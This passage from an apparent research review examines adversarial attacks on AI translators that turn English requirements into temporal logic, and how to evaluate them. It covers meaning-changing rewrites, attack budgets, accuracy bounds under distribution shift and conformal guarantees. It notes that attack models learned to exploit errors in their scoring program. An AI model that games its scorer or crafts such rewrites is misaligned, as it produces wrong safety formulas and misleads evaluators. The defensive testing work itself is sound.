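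Once the model is trained, it needs only one attempt per passage, so a budget that counts only queries made during the attack would miss nearly all of the effort. The rewrites also worked for German, so an attacker might be able to practice on one translator and then attack another without access to it.

The method doesn't carry over directly to temporal logic, because Zogaj and colleagues only loosely required rewrites to keep the original meaning. The reward penalized a rewrite if its embedding similarity to the original fell below 0.70. This limit is very permissive because even a negated sentence can score far higher. In one example, a sentence about a celebrity selling luxury to ordinary people became one about mixing with them. This was acceptable there because the raters compared each translation with the rewritten English. In temporal logic, a requirement whose meaning has changed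 needs a new reference formula. Without one, a correct translation of the rewrite would look like a successful attack.

A search can also exploit flaws in its scoring method. When training ran too long, the model began filling its text with the word "high", which kept lowering the estimated quality but made the text useless. Another version of the model learned to exploit errors in the program that scored it, while the main quality measure stayed slightly above its original level.

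A score based on logic is more reliable, because the search could reward weakening errors, which an automata tool can identify exactly. But this score is all or nothing. If a translator is right 95% of the time and the model writes eight versions of a sentence, all eight translations will be correct in about two thirds of cases (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, if failures are independent). In those cases, the model has no successful attack to learn from. The search might need to give partial credit at first, perhaps for inputs whose translations change between repeated runs.

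### What a direct test would have to report

The validity of the inputs matters even more here than in an ordinary paraphrase test, because a search for failures tends to collect invalid inputs. Suppose a program generates 1,000 rewordings, 50 of which change the meaning. The translator handles those 50 correctly, so its formulas differ from the reference and count as failures. If it fails on 2% of the other 950, that adds 19 genuine failures. The search then reports 69 failures, of which 72% are false, even though only 5% of the rewordings were invalid.

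*Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects inputs that defeat major AI translation tools and requires contributors to prove that each one is fair. They must supply a perfect translation and rules that any accurate translation must pass, and the input must be realistic and clear to another person. For temporal logic, an attacker could similarly submit a formula for the altered sentence, along with a few traces labeled as allowed or forbidden by that sentence. People who hadn't seen the formula would then judge the traces from the English alone, and the input wouldn't count if they disagreed with the attacker's labels.

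The budget should include every query, every repeated run and any training of the attack model. Success rates after 1, 5, 20 and 100 attempts would be more useful than a single figure. Testers should also give the same number of attempts to a program that picks valid rewordings at random. If random rewording finds a failure for 60% of requirements and the search finds one for 65%, the translator is fragile but the search has added little.

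Researchers also have to report what the attacker could read and change. RoboGuard's four access levels are a good precedent for varying read access, but a translator test would also need to vary write access, with separate results for instructions, documents, object names and stored examples. A combined score could hide that the translator resists altered instructions but copies any formula an attacker puts in its example store.

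To assess severity, testers can use the two equivalence checks to separate weakening errors from strengthening errors, but they need a further check for grounding. They should count an attack only after the system's usual safeguards have run, since a malformed formula that the parser rejects does little harm. The attacker should not be able to influence the program that decides whether an attack succeeded. In the LLaMAR study, one of the language models under attack also judged whether tasks were complete, so the researchers measured success with a separate program that read the simulator's true state.

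Finally, testers should repeat the search after telling the attacker how the defenses work. One defense is to restrict the input. Quansah and Bonnah note that translators based on fixed patterns guarantee correct output for requirements that fit those patterns, while neural translators accept any wording but don't guarantee correct output. Dantas and colleagues propose a translator with a formal proof of correctness for a limited form of English. But if a language model first rewrites ordinary sentences into that form, as in NeuroNL2LTL, an informed attacker will target the rewriting step, which the proof doesn't cover. Testers also need to measure clean accuracy with each defense on, because a translator that rejects every unusual sentence would be hard to attack but of little use.

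## Whether clean accuracy predicts behaviour under manipulation

Suppose a developer reports that a translator gets 99% of its test sentences right. A company might infer that it will get about 99% of the company's own requirements right, even if somebody tampers with the wording. That inference relies on four premises:

- The test sentences represent the sentences that the translator will receive.
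- The scoring rule accepts a formula if, and only if, it has the intended meaning.
- Errors fall evenly across sentences, so no kind of sentence is much riskier than another.
- Nobody selects sentences because the translator gets them wrong.

### How far an error rate can rise

Let P(x) be the probability of sentence x in the test, Q(x) its probability in use, and e(x) the chance that the translator gets it wrong. The error rate is ε = Σ P(x)e(x) in the test and ε′ = Σ Q(x)e(x) in use. If every sentence that occurs in use could also have occurred in the test, let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the factor by which x becomes more common. The average of w over the test distribution is 1, so

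ε′ = Σ P(x)w(x)e(x) = ε + Cov(w, e)

The covariance is zero if the mix of sentences stays the same as in the test set, or if the translator is equally likely to fail on every sentence, so a company needs only one of these conditions to hold. The error rate rises when sentences the translator tends to get wrong become more common, which is what an attacker tries to cause.

If no sentence becomes more than M times as likely as before, then w(x) ≤ M everywhere and

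ε′ ≤ Σ P(x) · M · e(x) = Mε

With ε = 1% and M = 10, the error rate can rise to at most 10%. For example, suppose 2% of the test sentences have an "until" inside a "whenever", as the loading-bay sentence does. The translator gets half of these wrong and everything else right, so ε is 1%. At a warehouse where 20% of requirements have this form, the error rate reaches the 10% limit.

The real increase is often smaller than the bound. In *SCP-NL2TL*, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B translated instructions into SpaTiaL, a temporal logic with spatial relations. The model got 3.7% of the simplest instructions wrong, 14.9% of the middle group and 30.9% of the most complex. If the groups are equally common, the average error rate is 16.5%. If every instruction then comes from the most complex group, M is 3 and the bound is 49.5%, but the actual error rate is 30.9%.

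The bound is useless against an attacker who can choose the exact sentence. With ε = 1%, it reaches 100% at M = 100. If the attacker always submits a sentence that made up one in a million of the test distribution, M is a million. If the test distribution never produces the sentence, no finite M exists. This is true of nearly anything a person would write when the test set is VLTL-Bench, because all its sentences come from 43 templates.

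Average accuracy can also hide successful attacks. If an attacker supplies 2% of a translator's inputs and the translator gets all of them wrong, while its error rate on the rest stays at 1%, the overall error rate is only 2.98%.

### How well the premises hold

A company can make a test set representative by drawing it from its own requirements and holding back the most recent ones. Clean accuracy should then predict accuracy in honest use well, as long as the requirements don't change much. A public benchmark is a weaker guide. When Quansah and colleagues left a subject area out of training, their translator gave a quarter to a third fewer correct answers in that area.

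Equivalence checking is exact, but the reference formula may be wrong or capture only one of several reasonable readings. The data behind *SCP-NL2TL* includes 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas. Another instruction says that if prop_1 holds then prop_2 does, and that "this scenario has to always hold" for the first 3 to 12 time units. GPT-5.2 wrote G[3,12](prop_1 → prop_2), which counts as an error because the reference is G(prop_1 → G[3,12] prop_2). GPT-5.2's formula seems to fit the English at least as well as the reference does.

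Such mistakes usually lower a score, so a translator may be better than its clean accuracy suggests. But they can raise the score of a model that has learned the benchmark's conventions. A T5 fine-tuned for this benchmark got about 2% of its translations wrong, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2 with twenty examples in its prompt. T5 is a far weaker model in general, so familiarity with the conventions probably explains much of the difference.

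Errors are rarely spread evenly. On the simplest LTL instructions in the same study, 52.9% of GPT-5.2's errors were confused operators and 41.9% concerned scope or nesting, while wrong propositions were nearly absent. An attacker who knew this would rearrange clauses rather than change the nouns. Developers can report accuracy separately for each kind of sentence, so that a company can recompute the average for its own mix. This works for differences between users who aren't attacking the system, provided the reported categories separate the kinds of sentence that matter.

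The premise that nobody selects for failure can be false even when only trusted engineers use the translator, because people who want correct formulas can select for wrong ones without meaning to. Suppose a synthesis tool finds no controller for a formula, and the engineer rewords the requirement, keeping its meaning, until the tool finds one. If no controller can satisfy the requirement, synthesis will fail for every correct translation, so the formula that finally succeeds must be wrong.

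### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can guarantee a success rate without assuming that the underlying model is accurate. It uses calibration examples, whose correct answers are known, and gives each a score that is higher the worse the model did on it. If a new input comes from the same source as the n calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, ignoring ties. If the cutoff is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the new score is therefore at or below the cutoff with probability at least 1 − α. For n = 200 and α = 5%, k is 191.

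*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to LTL. GPT-4o builds each formula one operator or proposition at a time. At every step, the program queries the model ten times for the next symbol and uses the share of answers that give a symbol as the model's confidence in it. The program does the same with a second model, DeepSeek-V3. The score of a calibration example is 1 minus the lowest confidence in the correct symbol across both models and all steps.

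For a new sentence, the cutoff determines which symbols remain as candidates at each step. If GPT-4o has only one candidate, the program adds it to the formula. If it has several, the program keeps those that are also candidates for DeepSeek, and if more than one is left, a user picks one. If the right symbol isn't among them, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

The final formula is guaranteed to be correct with probability at least 1 − α if the new sentence comes from the same distribution as the calibration sentences and the user picks the right symbol whenever it is offered. This probability is an average over sentences, so the formula can be wrong much more often for a particular kind of sentence.

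Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on 200 delivery and transport tasks and tested it on 20 more, repeating this ten times for each target. They then kept the calibration tasks but tested the system on new kinds of task, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring.

| Target | Success on familiar tasks | Formulas needing a user's help | Success on new kinds of task | Formulas needing a user's help |
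|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the system came within a percentage point of every target with little help from users, though without DeepSeek they had to help with 30% to 36.5% of the formulas. On the new tasks, with a 99% target, failures rose from 0.8% to 15.5%, while the share of formulas needing help rose only from 4% to 6%. An operator who relied on requests for help as a warning would have noticed very little. Some of the failures may have been translations that a user stopped, which are less harmful than wrong formulas.

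The guarantee also depends on who wrote the calibration formulas. One instruction tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" delivering a pass, and Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that this has two readings. They chose one, and warn that a user who means the other would face a distribution shift even though the wording is the same. Any mistakes in the reference formulas would also carry over. The paper gives G ¬crate_8 as the formula for "Never pick up crate 8", but under its own naming rules this forbids the robot from going near the crate. This may only be a misprint, but if it were in the calibration data, the guarantee would be that the translator reproduces the error.

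### Accepting or rejecting a finished formula

*SCP-NL2TL* works with any translator and decides whether to accept each finished formula. It scores each formula by averaging two warning signs. One is how much the formula's back-translation differs from the original instruction. The other is how many of five repeated translations differ from the most common one. Both are needed because a model can be consistently wrong. When GPT-5.2's repeated translations into signal temporal logic all agreed, 37.5% were still incorrect.

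The system accepts formulas that score at or below a cutoff. It uses the highest cutoff for which

(wrong calibration formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 calibration examples and a risk budget α of 10%, it can accept at most 19 wrong formulas. This guarantees that a new formula will be both accepted and wrong with probability at most α, again assuming that calibration and test inputs come from the same distribution.

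When translating instructions into signal temporal logic, GPT-5.2 got 42% to 55% of them wrong, depending on their complexity. With a risk budget that allowed accepted wrong formulas for up to 10% of instructions, the rate fell to between 6.9% and 9.7%. Much of that reduction came from rejecting formulas, and with one cutoff for all levels of complexity, the system accepted only 34.7% of them. If it used its whole budget, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong. A company could easily mistake a 10% risk budget for a promise that 90% of accepted formulas are right.

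Rejecting everything always satisfies the guarantee, but it leaves the user with no formula. On the simplest LTL instructions, where GPT-5.2's error rate was 64.9%, the system rejected everything at budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%.

Another test kept the cutoff fixed while changing the complexity of the instructions. The share of instructions that led to an accepted wrong formula exceeded the 10% budget in four of six mismatched combinations, at 10.9% to 15.1%. But it was also 12.5% and 13.7% in two of the three combinations with no mismatch, where the guarantee should have held on average. The test therefore can't show how much of the excess was due to the change in complexity.

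*SCP-NL2TL* also uses a filter to reject instructions whose embeddings are unusually far from those of known examples. The filter brought three of the four excessive risks below 10% but left the largest unchanged. A small malicious edit would probably pass the filter, because even negating a sentence may barely change its embedding.

### What a shift can cost

According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), a shift can lower a conformal guarantee by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If sentences unlike any in the calibration distribution replace 10% of a translator's inputs, the distance is 0.10 and a 95% guarantee becomes 85%. If they replace all the inputs, the distance is 1 and there is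 no guarantee.

This is a worst case. The new tasks in the *ConformalNL2LTL* test used different actions from the calibration tasks, so the distance was effectively 1, yet the system still translated about 80% to 85% of them correctly. GPT-4o's general knowledge of English and LTL carried over, which the theory doesn't account for. The result is encouraging evidence that clean accuracy predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks, but nobody had chosen those tasks to make the system fail.

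Statistical methods can correct for some shifts between calibration data and the data seen in use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, learn formulas from recorded behavior instead of English. They estimate how much more common each kind of recording is in use than in the calibration data, and weight the calibration examples accordingly. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is also small when plenty of data has accumulated since the last abrupt change. Both approaches need examples from the new conditions, but an attacker can change tactics once the developers have recalibrated, and may need only one success.

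### Whether the better translator stays better

A company choosing between two translators may care more about which one is better than about their exact scores. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rankings of 34 language models changed when questions were paraphrased. They used about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4o-mini reword each one five times. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 28 models did worse on the reworded questions, five did about the same and one did better.

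The rankings barely changed, with Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones) above 0.9 on every benchmark. The 34 models form 561 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means that about 28 pairs changed order, ignoring ties. The wide spread of abilities helped keep the rankings stable, since average scores ranged from 24%, roughly what guessing would give, to 87%. Paraphrase could change the order more often among translators with similar scores.

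Lunardi and colleagues also found that, among models with at least 16 billion parameters, those with higher clean accuracy gave the same answer to different wordings more often (a correlation of 0.79). This is partly because a model that gets nearly every wording right must also be consistent. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, since some of the weakest gave the same wrong answer however the question was worded.

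In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters, looking for edits to MMLU questions that would lower one chosen model's accuracy without lowering that of the others. A program tried changes to words or characters, and in some runs it kept only edits that made the target model answer incorrectly while the other two still answered correctly. They found such edits, and some attacks lowered the score of the model that originally did best to below that of another model. The samples were small, and some word changes may have altered the meaning of the questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

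The two studies are compatible because they used different methods to select wordings. If translator A leads translator B by g points on clean text, the order reverses only if A's loss exceeds B's by more than g points. GPT-4o-mini reworded the questions without regard to how any particular model would answer, so most models lost accuracy and large leads survived. Dubrovsky and colleagues searched for edits that maximised the difference in losses.

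This selection can have a strong effect even when two translators are equally good. Suppose translators A and B each independently fail on 5% of the wordings of every requirement. The chance that A fails and B succeeds on a given wording is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%, so an attacker with 20 wordings to choose from will find at least one such wording for about 62% of requirements. By choosing these wordings wherever they exist, the attacker can lower A's score to about 38% and leave B's near 100%, or can favour A by choosing wordings on which only B fails.

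Rankings can also change without an attacker. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that the rankings of 20 models varied widely when researchers reworded the instructions given with every question. Changing shared instructions can affect a model's answers throughout a test, whereas the effects of rewording thousands of questions separately tend to average out. Edits that change the meaning can also reorder models, as happened with Gemini-3.1-Pro and ProofBridge in Gui and colleagues' Lean tests.

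### Whether stronger models will close the gap

Many tests of translators into temporal logic used models that are now old, and progress in formalizing mathematics has been very fast. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026), a mathematician, describes using teams of AI agents to formalize research papers in Lean. One of his own papers, 145 pages long, took about 36 hours. Six months earlier, he hadn't expected to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year.

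Most of that work is writing proofs, which Lean can check, though it can't check whether the theorem is the one somebody meant. Course slides from the Vietnamese mathematics institute VIASM (2026) illustrate this with the claim that every prime above 2 is odd. A bad translation adds the assumption that the prime equals 4, and Lean accepts the proof because no such prime exists. In Armstrong's method, the agents write the most important statements first and freeze them so later work can't alter them. A requirement in LTL is like one of those statements, except that usually no proof follows it.

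Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) provide closer evidence in *Beyond Compilation* because they tested the translation of statements alone. For 227 statements from university textbooks, a GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83% of GPT-6 Astra's translations, 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's, and only 21% of GPT-5.2's own single-attempt translations. The 83% understates the newer models' accuracy, because a review found that only four of their 54 rejected translations were wrong. The newest models make few mistakes on clear, self-contained statements.

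Longer texts remain harder. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on linking informal mathematics to its formal counterpart. Their pooled F1 score, which falls with both missed and false links, was 37.6%. Checking the translation of a whole requirements document involves a similar matching task.

If the progress on single statements carries over to temporal logic, it will help with changes in wording that aren't meant to cause errors. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% also cuts Mε tenfold, so with M = 10 the error rate could rise to at most 1%. An attacker would also need more attempts.

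Ambiguity is a different problem, because the missing information isn't in the text. If 60% of the people who write a certain sentence mean W and 40% mean U, any translator that returns one formula will be wrong for at least 40% of them. Ma and colleagues found that the most common failures on industrial aerospace requirements involved ambiguity or missing context, such as unstated timing that the model couldn't infer without domain knowledge. A translator can ask for clarification instead of guessing, as *ClarifySTL* (2026) does for signal temporal logic. If it guesses, a dishonest contractor could exploit the ambiguity.

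The evidence on how stronger models handle manipulated text is mixed. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered steps in mathematical arguments to make them invalid, then had eight systems translate the original and altered versions into Lean. If Lean could prove the translation of an invalid step, the system had silently corrected it. In one case, an edit made a claim about a real number x false, but the model Kimina declared x a natural number. The premise 3ˣ = 5 then had no solution, so the false claim followed automatically.

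All four systems fine-tuned for formalization often silently corrected altered text, and those that scored best on clean, valid steps did so the most. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made far fewer silent corrections, so greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to more of them.
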